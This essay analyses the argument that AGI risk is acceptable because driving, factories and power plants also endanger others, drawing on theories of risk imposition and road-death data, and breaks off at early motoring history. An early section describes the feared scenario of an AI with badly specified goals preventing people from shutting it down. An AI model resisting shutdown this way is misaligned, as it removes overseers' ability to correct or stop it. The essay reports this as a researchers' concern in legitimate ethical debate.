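# Driving, factories and power plants as comparisons for the risk of building AGI

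## What is the argument from everyday risk to AGI?

The argument from everyday risk is a defence of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Some researchers fear that AGI could kill everyone. People who use the argument reply that driving to work and running factories and power plants also endanger others, yet hardly anyone thinks these activities must stop. If those risks are acceptable, the existence of a risk from AGI cannot by itself be enough reason to forbid building it.

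In 2026 the writer Nicholas Decker made the argument in a few sentences of a longer essay, *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title inverts that of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller that Nate Soares co-wrote. In the podcast *Will AI Kill Us All?*, Bateman and Soares (2025) discussed the book's thesis that superintelligent AI could destroy all humans and that governments should act together to stop it. Il Foglio's *Why we won't die buried under a mountain of AI-generated paper clips* (2026) starts from the same premise as Decker, that no human activity is free of risk, and mentions that a person is more likely to die in an accident while vacuuming than by murder.

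### AGI and the catastrophe that critics fear

Researchers have no agreed definition of AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites commentators who deny that anyone will ever build it, as well as Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, who has suggested that some commercial models are already a kind of AGI. Her evidence is that Claude, Anthropic's own model, writes code about as well as the company's best engineers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares several definitions. OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI by economic impact and performance at tasks, but doesn't specify which tasks count or how many make up "most". Expert surveys often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A psychometric definition divides general intelligence into ten domains,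 including reasoning and memory, and adapts existing human tests to measure AI on each. Forecasters have to choose a definition, but the argument from everyday risk doesn't depend on which one, because the danger in dispute comes from systems that could outperform people at most mental work, whether or not they are called AGI.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a comparably grave, permanent loss of control over the future. Researchers who think AGI could cause one worry more about badly specified goals than about malice. A capable system pursuing such a goal might treat people as an obstacle, and might stop them from switching it off because shutdown would leave its task unfinished. According to BusinessToday's *Could AI really kill us all?*, which summarises an analysis in MIT Technology Review, the possible damage grows with the autonomy and access that people give such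 a system. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Others doubt this reasoning. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND calls such forecasts "prophecies" because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. He and his colleagues studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate as possible routes to extinction. They could not rule it out, but they found that anyone attempting it would face significant constraints. The Oxford AI researcher Branton DeMoss, interviewed by Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity*, objects that the story took shape before deep learning, the technique behind current AI, and has not changed since. The computer scientists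 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, expect ordinary institutions to keep AI under control, as they did electricity.

### The argument in steps

Philosophers call an act risk imposition when it exposes other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of a man who makes toast and so exposes his neighbour to a chance of dying in a fire. She might die in a fire anyway, so the man imposes only the chance that she dies because of the toast, which Smith puts at something like one in billions.

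Decker aims his driving example at deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they bring about more good than harm. He has separate arguments for utilitarians, who judge acts by the welfare they produce. The headline of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* is the sort of prohibition he has in mind. Decker thinks that a deontologist can hardly oppose AGI without hypocrisy, because she too may run somebody over while driving to work or give the flu to someone she talks to. Even playing outside could lead to extinction, he argues, because someone might catch the disease that wipes out humanity. "Clearly, risking the death of others cannot itself be the end of the argument," he writes. In his view, anyone who then disputes the numbers has "acceded to consequentialism", the doctrine that only outcomes make acts right or wrong.

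Filled out to its strongest form, the argument runs as follows.

1. People constantly act in ways that give others some chance of death. They drive, pass on infections, and run factories and power plants.
2. Much of this conduct is permissible, and critics of AGI engage in it themselves.
3. So exposing others to a chance of death is not wrong in itself.
4. Developing AGI exposes others to a chance of death, without making their deaths certain.
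5. **AGI risk is the same sort of risk as driving.** The two differ only in quantities: how probable the harm is, how great it would be, and how much good comes with it.
6. So whether people may develop AGI depends on those quantities alone.

Decker never states the premise shown in bold, which is the one that needs support. A critic can agree with everything through line 3. A single permissible case refutes a rule that forbids all cases, so driving refutes the rule "never risk another person's life" no matter how little a car has in common with an AI system. To get from line 3 to the conclusion, a defender has to use driving as a precedent, and a precedent only covers cases that resemble it in the relevant ways.

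In *Fallacies of risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) describes a "sheer size fallacy", the argument that because people accept X, and Y is a smaller risk than X, they should accept Y. A company might tell residents to put up with a chemical because lightning is more likely to kill them. But the residents aren't choosing between the chemical and lightning. Hansson argues that a comparison of risks can guide a decision directly only if the risks belong to alternatives within that decision, as when a farmer chooses between two pesticides. He adds that people usually accept a risk only as part of a package that includes its benefits. Decker never claims that AGI is safer than driving, so he does not commit the fallacy in its plain form. But the point about packages still applies to his argument, because a person who accepts traffic has accepted the danger together with mobility, speed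 limits and compulsory insurance, and may reject the same danger in a different package.

Smith gives a counterexample to the proposal that people have a right only against risks above some threshold, say one in 500,000. He imagines a man with 100,000 revolvers, one of which holds a single bullet. The man picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims at an innocent person's head and pulls the trigger. Each revolver has six chambers, so the victim's chance of death is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold. With enough revolvers, it would fall below the risk from a toaster. Yet a bystander could rightly use force to stop him, the state could rightly punish him, and no amount of fun could justify what he did, none of which is true of making toast.

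Philosophers disagree about what accounts for the difference. Robert Nozick, whose examples of ordinary risk were mining, running trains and driving, pointed out that the revolver game has no value for society and is not a normal part of people's lives. Smith objects that even if toasters were rare, making toast would still be nothing like the game. David McCarthy attributed the difference to intention, because the gunman means to impose a risk while the toast-maker only foresees one. Smith replies with the example of a man whose toaster is broken and who plays the game only because a third party has promised him toast for it. This man doesn't want to endanger anybody, but his conduct is hardly better than the gunman's. Smith's reply bears on AGI because developers who take the danger seriously cannot excuse themselves merely by not wanting a catastrophe.

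The threshold proposal also counts against Decker's remark about consequentialism, because it is a theory of rights even though it includes a numerical threshold. Someone who holds it can argue about how large the AGI risk is and still deny that outcomes alone decide the question.

Critics of AGI have made their own comparisons. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, asked readers whether they would board a plane if half of its engineers saw a 10 percent chance of a crash that would kill everyone aboard. Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, imagined a breakthrough in nuclear power that brings cheap, abundant energy and a 10 percent chance of killing all human life within 50 years, and he expected most people to hold off. Both examples are persuasive mostly because they assume a 10 percent risk.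 Decker could accept them and say that they prove his point, since he thinks that figure is what remains in dispute.

### Tolerating, estimating and permitting

When people call a risk "acceptable", they may mean that the public lives with it and demands no change, that the public has correctly estimated it to be low, or that it is permissible to impose it. Only the third claim supports the argument for building AGI, and evidence for the first two does not establish it.

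James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, spoke to Broad and Metz in September 2026 about how people tolerate risks and how they estimate them. "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones," he said. On estimation, he said that because people drive more often than they fly, they think of airlines as dangerous compared with cars, "when they're really not". He said AI causes great social concern because people neither understand it nor feel they control it.

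Hammitt's example does not show that people fear AGI only because it is new, though a defender of AGI might draw that conclusion. Crash records can show that nervous flyers are wrong about planes, but there is no comparable record for checking fears about AGI. A worry about control is also not a mistake about probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) calls the term "risk perception" misleading because people's sense of how serious a danger is depends partly on things that standard measures of risk leave out, including control. Novelty may not even increase fear in the way Hammitt describes. Wiggins thinks that AI feels benign to many people, who see it as a tool that makes daily life a little easier, and that a high probability of disaster can leave them unmoved while the disaster seems abstract.

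People can also estimate a risk accurately and tolerate it without their tolerance having any bearing on whether others may impose it on them. The Indian Express' *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* likens the public's calm about AI to that of a smoker who knows the harm and keeps smoking. Even if he has the odds exactly right, it does not follow that a stranger may expose him to the same odds. Decker's essay makes it easy to confuse taking a risk with imposing one, because it draws on everyday risk twice. Besides the driving example, he argues that people now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, since they risk death daily for lesser pleasures. But the risks people take for their own pleasure are largely risks to themselves, whereas the driver endangers somebody else.

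Experts on how large a risk is have no special authority on whether it is permissible. Hansson calls the opposite view the technocratic fallacy, because how dangerous something is may be a scientific question, but deciding whether to accept the danger also requires value judgements that science cannot supply. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, likewise separates the question of when it is ethical to impose a risk from the question of how to define or evaluate it. She contrasts the danger from a liquefied natural gas facility, which its neighbours mostly have not chosen, with the danger from a fatty diet, which the eater mostly has chosen.

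### Four features of everyday risks

A background risk is one that society expects people to bear, without compensation, as part of living together. The chance that a careful driver will hit a pedestrian is the usual example. The pedestrian cannot demand that he stay at home, and he owes her nothing for the danger alone, though he may owe her a great deal if he injures her. If AGI risk were a background risk too, the comparison would have the support it lacks. The legal theorist George Fletcher and Hansson have each proposed a theory of which risks people may impose on one another. In less theoretical terms, a defender can point to four features of driving, factories and power plants. The risks are mutual, meaning that people impose them on each other in roughly equal degree. They are small for each person. People can avoid them at a bearable cost. And the activity repays those it endangers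 with benefits that spread well beyond its owners. A defender would fill in the details like this:

| Feature | A driver | A factory's neighbour | A power plant's neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual | Endangers other drivers about as much as they endanger her | Works or trades in an economy that puts similar risks on people near other factories | Uses electricity from a grid whose other plants endanger other people |
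| Small per person | Adds a minute chance of death for any one person on each trip | Faces a slight yearly chance of death from emissions or an explosion | Faces a slight yearly chance of death from pollution or an accident |
| Avoidable | Can drive less, or take the train | Can move away, or press the authorities for stricter controls | Can move away, or oppose the plant's licence |
| Repaid by broad benefits | Reaches work and shops, and buys goods that came by road | Gains from jobs, local taxes and cheaper goods | Gains from a reliable supply of power |

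A small risk to each person is not enough without the other three conditions. Smith borrows McCarthy's example of a man who wants to dispose of a toxic chemical in secret. He can tip it into a pond he shares with one neighbour, who then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harmful exposure, or into a river, where each of a million people downstream has a one-in-a-million chance. The risk to each person is a thousand times lower with the river. But if the million chances are independent, the probability that he harms at least one person is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or just over 63 percent (Smith gives 64). The people downstream impose no similar risk on him, can't avoid the danger because they don't know about it, and get no benefit from it.

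## Why may we impose some risks on others without asking them?

If people had a right never to face a risk that somebody else created, a man who tipped a toxic chemical into a river would violate the rights of everyone downstream, and so would anyone who drove through their town. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) argues that a right against harm seems to bring with it a right against the chance of harm, but unless qualified, that second right would drastically limit everyone's freedom of action. Without any right against risk, however, nobody could object to a man firing at them with one of 100,000 revolvers, only one of which is loaded, unless he happened to fire the bullet. Steigleder proposes two rights that limit each other: a right not to be exposed by others to significant risks without sufficient reason, and a right, within limits, to act in ways that endanger others.

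Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a sufficient reason. Smith's revolver case is already a reason to doubt that a probability below some numerical threshold is enough. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives another, which he takes from Nozick. Under traditional theories of rights, stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. These theories set no minimum size for a harm that is certain to happen, so a minimum probability for a harm that may not happen can't be derived from them and has to come from elsewhere. Other proposals are based on the relationship between the person who creates the risk and the person who bears it.

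### The paradigm of reciprocity

Tort law determines when someone who injures another person has to pay for the injury. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argued that judges had traditionally decided such cases by comparing the risks that the two parties imposed on each other, an approach he called the paradigm of reciprocity. If the defendant and the victim endangered each other to roughly the same degree, the risk is reciprocal and the victim bears her own loss. If the defendant's risk was greater in degree and of a different order, it is nonreciprocal and she has a right to compensation. The court considers whether the defendant has an excuse, such as compulsion or unavoidable ignorance, only after it finds that the risk was nonreciprocal. Under this paradigm, the court does not consider how useful the defendant's activity is to society.

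Two motorists driving normally endanger each other equally, so neither owes the other anything if they collide. Fletcher calls such risks reciprocal whether they are grave, as he says they sometimes are among motorists, or minimal, as among ballplayers. A negligent driver imposes more danger than drivers ordinarily impose on one another, and she has to pay for the resulting harm. Pedestrians pose no comparable danger to cars, and Fletcher counted motoring as a whole as a nonreciprocal risk to them. Decker's driver who runs somebody over may therefore fall outside the reciprocal cases, unless the victim drives too.

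Aircraft are a sharper example of the same contrast. Two planes in the same airspace expose each other to the risk of a mid-air collision, so a pilot is liable for a collision only if he was negligent. A plane flying over a house endangers the people inside, who don't endanger it, so if it crashes on them, its owner has to pay even if nobody made a mistake.

Fletcher's main historical case is *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English decision unrelated to him. The defendant had a reservoir built on his own land, and the water broke through into an abandoned mine shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The law did not hold him responsible for his contractors' negligence, because they were independent, but the House of Lords still made him pay. Lord Cairns reasoned that the reservoir was a "non-natural" use of the land. Fletcher took the underlying point to be that it exposed miners in the area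 to a kind of danger they were not used to and did not impose in return. If the reservoir had stood in textile country, among other people's mills, dams and reservoirs, each owner would have threatened the others with flooding. Making the defendant pay would then only have replaced the risk of losing property with the risk of having to compensate a neighbour.

Whether a risk is reciprocal depends on the group a court compares the defendant with. Keeping a pet is a reciprocal risk within the whole community, since most people have pets, children or friends who create some danger for the neighbours. Bringing an unruly horse into a city creates more danger than that. Normal driving is a reciprocal risk among people who drive normally.

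Fletcher explained all these cases by a right to equal security. Each person has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else, a principle he modelled on John Rawls's first principle of justice. Someone who takes up a risky activity waives part of her own security, so she has no complaint when others doing the same thing injure her.

### The paradigm of reasonableness

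Fletcher contrasted this approach with the paradigm of reasonableness, which he thought had come to dominate American courts. A judge who follows it weighs the costs of the risk against its benefits for the whole community. If the benefits are greater, the victim gets nothing, however one-sided the risk was. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula in 1947. Someone who omits a precaution is liable if

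B < P × L,

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the loss that the accident would cause. Suppose that a streetcar company could spend $10,000 a year to remove a 1 percent yearly chance of a derailment that would cause $500,000 of harm. The expected loss is $5,000, so the company acts reasonably if it saves the money, and an injured bystander has no claim. Fletcher used streetcars that occasionally jump the tracks as one of his own examples, and he wondered why the passengers should prosper at the expense of innocent victims.

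The two paradigms often give the same answer. A court can leave colliding motorists to bear their own losses because they endangered each other equally, or because ordinary driving is good for society. The answers differ when a useful activity puts a nonreciprocal risk on outsiders, as aircraft noise, oil spills and air pollution can. Decker's argument can use driving as a precedent only if driving is acceptable because its benefits outweigh its costs. If driving is acceptable because drivers endanger one another equally, it does not support allowing an activity whose only merit is its large total benefit.

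### Who pays and what is permitted

Fletcher asks who must pay for an injury. A nonreciprocal risk entitles its victims to compensation, but it does not follow that anyone may stop the activity. The reservoir in *Rylands* was lawful. In 1910 the Supreme Court of Minnesota accepted that a captain had acted reasonably in keeping his ship tied to a dock through a two-day storm, but it still upheld a $500 award to the dock's owner for the damage. Fletcher wrote that society's interests may often require an unequal distribution of risk, and that compensation is a "surrogate" for the security the victim has lost. He thought tort law should tax useful activities without prohibiting them.

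A defender or critic of AGI who uses reciprocity to test what people may do has to add a premise about each kind of risk. For reciprocal risks, the premise is that people may impose a risk whenever its victims would have no claim to compensation. This is not always true. Fletcher allowed that two negligent drivers might impose reciprocal risks on each other, leaving neither with a claim against the other, but the state can still forbid both of them to drive negligently. The participants must also have good reason to want the shared activity.

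The natural premise is that people may impose nonreciprocal risks if they stand ready to pay for the injuries. This requires a defendant who can pay, a claimant who can collect, and a loss that money can make good. A damaged dock meets all these conditions, but a death meets them poorly because only the survivors can collect. Human extinction would leave nobody to pay or collect, so the promise of compensation could not make it permissible to risk extinction. A critic could conclude that people may not impose such a risk without some other justification, but this conclusion goes beyond tort law and needs its own moral argument.

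### Objections to reciprocity

Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, argues that Fletcher's theory does not fit tort law, which it is meant to explain. If the wrong is enjoying an activity that imposes more than a fair share of risk, a man commits it when he brings home an ocelot, a medium-sized wild cat, and not when the ocelot later mauls a child. He should therefore pay a tax on the risk whether or not it leads to harm, but tort law awards damages only for harm. This is a serious problem for a theory of compensation but less serious for a theory of permission, because people have to decide whether to permit an activity before it has hurt anyone.

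Hurd also doubts that anyone could carry out the comparison. To decide whether a pit bull's owner imposes a nonreciprocal risk on his neighbour, a court would have to count every way each of them endangers the other, including the neighbour's tractor, which could roll, his pond, which could flood, and the boomerang his child might throw. She regards this as only a practical difficulty and thinks the deeper problem is that risks have no natural kinds. An ocelot pounces from high places, so it could be classed as a "risk from above" along with a heavy safe hung over a pavement, aeroplanes, pigeons and golf balls. Depending on how much detail we use to describe risks, we could count all of them as alike or no two as alike.

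Fletcher saw the problem himself. He asked whether the risks offset each other if one man drives a car and another rides a bicycle, or if one plays baseball in the street while the other hunts quail in the woods behind his house. He thought choosing the level of description was a matter of judgement. Hurd thought this admission should have led Fletcher to abandon the theory. At the least, the problem limits what reciprocity can prove about AGI. Drivers and AI developers do the same kind of thing if we describe it as imposing "a chance of killing someone", but few people do anything comparable in return if we describe AI development as imposing "a chance of killing everyone". The conclusion depends on which description we use, and reciprocity gives us no reason to prefer either.

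Hurd's moral objection is that an unknown risk that never leads to harm makes nobody worse off. If a person walks under the suspended safe without noticing it and it stays up, her life has gone no worse. If the physical world is deterministic, the safe was never going to fall on her, and the "risk" only reflects what an observer did not know. Hurd concludes that an act that harms nobody wrongs nobody. Steigleder describes a reply by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry, who agrees that risks are not harms but argues that imposing one can still infringe a right, because people have an interest in the safety of their basic interests. Hurd still accepts that the state may punish reckless conduct that injures nobody, and she distinguishes wronging someone from being culpable. On her view, the man with the revolvers wrongs no one if he fires an empty chamber, but the law may still treat him as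 a criminal.

Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, considers whether fairness, standing or causation could explain why nonreciprocity matters morally, and finds none of these explanations compelling. He then argues from cases that two other considerations override nonreciprocity: how far either party could have avoided the risk, and how the benefits of the activity are distributed. A variation on *Rylands* illustrates how these can differ between parties even when the risks are reciprocal. Two neighbours own equally dangerous reservoirs, but one needs his for drinking water and cannot make it safer, while the other keeps his for ornament and could drain it in an afternoon. If both reservoirs burst, it seems unfair to treat the owners alike merely because they endangered each other equally.

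Like Fletcher, Slavny writes about liability to compensate, so his conclusion must also be extended to cover whether imposing the risk is permissible. The extension is fairly natural, because a person who gains nothing from an activity and cannot escape it has a strong objection to it even before an accident happens.

### An equitable system of risk-taking

Hansson asks when people may expose others to risk. He starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed, which holds unless something overrides it, and calls the problem of finding what overrides it the "exemption problem". He tries a series of rules, each fixing a fault in the one before. He does not require everyone's actual consent, since that would let any resident veto all the traffic in a town.

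1. *People may impose a risk if a greater benefit outweighs it.* This permits them to endanger one person solely for the benefit of someone else.
2. *They may impose it only if the person at risk gains more than she risks.* This would stop almost all traffic, since a Stockholm resident gains nothing from the journeys of drivers she does not know.
3. *They may also impose it as part of a system in which several people bear the same risk, provided that she gains from the system overall.* Driving passes this test, because each person who accepts the danger from other drivers may drive as well. But the rule allows people to exchange only risks of the same kind.
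4. *They may impose it as part of any social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.* A woman lives near a factory whose product she never uses, but she does use the product of a distant factory. One of that factory's neighbours uses only the product made near her. Each bears a risk for the other's benefit, and both can come out ahead.
5. *The system must also be equitable.* Otherwise a society could assign all the dangerous work to a lower class whose members were only marginally better off than they would be outside society, while a protected upper class took most of the gains.

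The fifth rule is the one Hansson defends. He had first published it the year before, and he presents it as preliminary. It allows reciprocity to justify a risk but doesn't make it the only justification. It also avoids part of the difficulty of sorting risks into kinds, since people can exchange different dangers as long as each gets a fair share of the advantages. Hansson says in a note that a right the system overrides does not disappear but need only give way, which leaves room for continuing duties to the people at risk.

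Hansson contrasts his rule with ordinary risk–benefit analysis, where a risk is acceptable if total benefits exceed total risks. A polluting factory in Sweden might pass that test because the whole country gains from it, even though the people next door bear all the health risk and receive a much smaller share of the money. Under Hansson's rule, the factory's owners must also justify exposing a particular neighbour, whom he calls Ms. Smith, to the pollution.

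The weak point of Hansson's rule is the word "system". If the system is the whole modern economy, almost any new risk could pass, because nearly everyone is better off with the economy than without it. A company could then use the benefits of roads and hospitals to justify adding a dangerous product. If the system is only the new product, far fewer risks will pass, and some that seem harmless will fail. Hansson says that his rule needs further specification, and much of a dispute over AGI would be about what to count as the system.

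### Ex ante contractualism

According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only for reasons that concern them individually, so many small complaints never add up to a big one. It is also unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Contractualists therefore hold that it is wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort.

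The theory is harder to apply to risk, because someone's burden might be either the injury or only the chance of it. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and never flies. His lifetime chance of being severely injured by falling aircraft debris is one in a million. Ten million people are in the same position, so the expected number of injuries is ten. Can any of them reasonably reject a principle that permits air travel?

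Ex ante contractualists judge the principle by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends a version of this view. If a policy gives a person a probability p of a loss L, the strength of her objection is roughly p × L, minus whatever she gains from the policy. Ex ante contractualists then compare the strongest objection to permitting the activity with the strongest objection to banning it. In Endörfer's example, $500,000 would compensate Jeb for the injury, so his objection is worth 0.000001 × $500,000, or 50 cents. Someone who had to give up flying would lose far more than 50 cents. On this view, air travel is therefore permissible, even though Jeb gains nothing from it and imposes no similar risk on the passengers.

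Ex post contractualists count the injury in full, since somebody will almost certainly suffer it, even if nobody can say who. Losing an arm is a greater burden than losing the chance to fly, so on this view the victims can reject air travel unless they receive enough compensation. Most people find it implausible that air travel should be banned, which is a large part of why the ex ante view appeals to them.

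Because contractualists refuse to add up complaints, they can also end up rejecting the option that saves the most lives. Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who then has a 90 percent chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one in a thousand chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and ten if the gas is released. Hansson uses the example to argue that a rational person might still refuse to send the repairman. On the ex ante test, the repairman's objection is 900 times as strong as any one neighbour's, and the neighbours cannot combine theirs.

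For policies with several stages, Frick adds that every stage must be justifiable to each person at the time it happens. Suppose a government chose someone by lottery for a lethal medical experiment that would save many others. The lottery might improve everyone's prospects, but once the chosen person is known, they can reject the experiment.

Endörfer's objection concerns what happens to Jeb after the accident. Airlines could offer everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance, or they could pay $500,000 to each person who is actually injured. A person who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer the second offer, because the two are worth the same. If the airlines raised the advance payment to a dollar, such a person would have to prefer it. Jeb could then lose an arm and have no further claim, a result that Endörfer calls callous. He considers the reply that people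 are risk-averse and would want the larger payment after an accident. But a high enough advance payment, perhaps $10,000, would persuade even a moderately cautious person to give up the later one, and Jeb's injury would again go uncompensated.

Contractualists disagree about how to respond. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* recommends an ex post approach, because the ex ante view has other implications contractualists would find very hard to accept. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* tries to combine the two by counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. This matters for the comparison with everyday risk because the fact that each person's chance of death is small weakens the case against an activity much more on the ex ante view than on the ex post view.

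### The four features under each theory

Risks are easier to defend when they are mutual, small, avoidable and broadly beneficial. The reasons differ between theories, and no theory requires all four features.

| Theory | Mutual | Small per person | Avoidable | Repaid by broad benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fletcher's reciprocity | Decisive | Not required | Relevant to the defendant's excuses | Irrelevant |
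| Reasonableness | Not required | Lowers the total cost | Relevant through the cost of precautions | Decisive, whoever receives them |
| Slavny's alternative | Overridden by the other considerations | Not one of his two considerations | Central | Central, including who receives them |
| Hansson's equitable system | One way to satisfy the rule | Makes it easier for benefits to outweigh the risk | Not required | Central, and the person at risk must get a fair share |
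| Ex ante contractualism | Not required | Central | Relevant if a safer policy is available | Relevant, even if others receive them |

The theories lead to different verdicts on the man with the toxic chemical. Fletcher's approach entitles anyone he injures downstream to compensation, and both of Slavny's considerations also favour the victims. Hansson's rule forbids the dumping unless it is part of a fair arrangement that benefits the people downstream. A judge applying the test of reasonableness would compare the cost of safe disposal with the harm from one expected exposure, and could side with the man if safe disposal were expensive enough.

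Ex ante contractualism is the theory most favourable to the man, because each person's chance of harm is so small, but the people downstream may still have a good objection. Endörfer reports an argument by Yunmeng Cai that people can reasonably reject a risk if a lower risk would bring a similar benefit. On this argument, the man may not use the river if he could dispose of the chemical safely at little extra cost. If a defender of AGI relies on each person's risk being small, it also matters whether developers could get similar benefits more safely.

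## Do driving, factories and power plants deserve their status as acceptable risks?

Anyone who uses driving as a precedent for AGI assumes that driving itself is acceptable. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr based a method on a similar assumption in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He thought that society had found by trial and error an acceptable balance between the benefits of its technologies and the deaths they cause. If he was right, accident statistics show what risks people find acceptable, and a government can use them to decide how dangerous a new technology may be. Economists call preferences inferred from behavior "revealed preferences".

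### Inferring acceptable risk from conduct

Starr estimated the deaths per hour of exposure for several activities and plotted them against the benefit per person in dollars. He drew one curve for voluntary activities, such as skiing and hunting, and another for involuntary ones, such as living with electric power. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The accepted risk R also seemed to rise with about the third power of the benefit B,

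R ∝ B³,

so an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous. Starr suggested as well that people judge other risks against the death rate from disease.

Starr's results weaken the comparison between AGI and a hobby such as skiing. Most people who would die in an AGI catastrophe have not volunteered for the risk, so by his measure they should tolerate only a tiny fraction of the risk that skiers accept. Starr also put motor vehicles on the curve for involuntary risks, along with commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards.

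The involuntary curve rested on only those four points, and Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, showed that they were weak evidence. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so he had placed that point arbitrarily. When Otway and Cohen removed it and fitted a line to the other three, risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit, so doubling the benefit would multiply the acceptable risk by about 64. For voluntary activities they found a power of 1.8, which would multiply it by about 3.5. The two fitted lines crossed, so the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risks depended on the level of benefit, and Otway and Cohen called any single figure speculative. The benefit estimates were just as uncertain. Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 per person by estimating how much national income would fall without it, whereas the output of the whole utilities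 sector suggested $100 at most. Otway and Cohen added that Starr had hedged his results and that others had cited them less carefully.

Better data would not remove the moral difficulty. Some of the Londoners who breathed coal smoke through the nineteenth century didn't know what it was doing to them, and others knew but had no say. Starr's method would still count their continued exposure as evidence that they found the smoke acceptable.

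For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge 30 activities and technologies. Some participants rated each item's benefits to society and others rated its risk of death. All said how much safer each item would have to become, or how much riskier it could be, for its risk to be acceptable. They also rated the risks on nine attributes, including how voluntary, controllable, new and dreaded they were, and whether they killed people one at a time or in large numbers.

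The participants generally thought current risks too high, and their ratings of existing risk had little systematic relationship to their ratings of benefit. Both findings count against the idea that society had already found acceptable balances, because participants should then have been content with current risks, and the more dangerous activities should have been more beneficial. Fischhoff and colleagues found a relationship only when they compared benefit with the levels of risk that participants called acceptable. People would tolerate more risk from more beneficial activities, as Starr had supposed. The nine attributes reduced to two dimensions, roughly how unfamiliar a risk was and how severe its consequences were, which helped to predict how much risk people would accept for a given benefit.

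The sample was small and unrepresentative, and participants gave up nothing by telling a researcher that cars should be safer. Still, they weighed danger against benefit when asked to, which supports the view that the size of the benefit matters. But they did not endorse the trades that society had already made, a distinction that a defender of AGI might miss. They ranked motor vehicles second only to nuclear power in perceived risk, so these participants at least were not tolerating traffic because they thought it was safe.

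### Who dies on the road

According to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Road traffic injuries* (2026), crashes kill about 1.19 million people a year and are the leading cause of death for people aged 5 to 29. Driving is not a fully mutual risk, because most of the people killed were not putting others in similar danger. More than half are what safety researchers call vulnerable road users. According to the Pan American Health Organization's *Despite notable progress, road safety remains urgent global issue*, pedestrians make up 23 percent of deaths, riders of motorcycles and other powered two- and three-wheelers 21 percent, cyclists 6 percent, and users of e-scooters and similar devices 3 percent.

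These groups differ in how much danger they create. A motorcyclist can easily kill a pedestrian, so the danger between him and the people around him is partly mutual. Fletcher counted motoring as a nonreciprocal risk to people on foot because a pedestrian can hardly kill a driver. Many pedestrians also drive, and over a lifetime they may impose about as much danger as they face, but this isn't true of children or of adults who have never owned a car.

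The one-sided part of the risk, which falls on pedestrians and cyclists, has also grown while total road deaths have fallen. Down To Earth's *Road traffic deaths declined overall but those of cyclists and pedestrians rose* reports that total deaths fell by 5 percent between 2010 and 2021, while pedestrian deaths rose by 3 percent to 274,000 and cyclist deaths rose by over 20 percent to 71,000.

Low- and middle-income countries have around 60 percent of the world's vehicles and 92 percent of its road deaths, which is nearly eight times as many deaths per vehicle as in rich countries. Low-income countries have only 1 percent of the vehicles, yet their residents run three times the risk of those in high-income countries. These gaps show that driving is not a single risk that everyone has accepted on the same terms. They do not prove that rich drivers impose risks on the poor, since a driver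 in Stockholm does not endanger a pedestrian in Kampala. But where few people own cars, a pedestrian is also less likely to be a driver at other times, so it is harder to say that she gets something equivalent in return for the risk she bears.

### How streets came to belong to cars

The risks of driving were much more one-sided when few people owned cars and everyone else used the street for walking, trading and play. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the case of Henry Bliss, the first person in the United States to be killed by a car. An electric taxi ran over him in New York in September 1899 as he stepped off a trolley car. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter, but he was acquitted.

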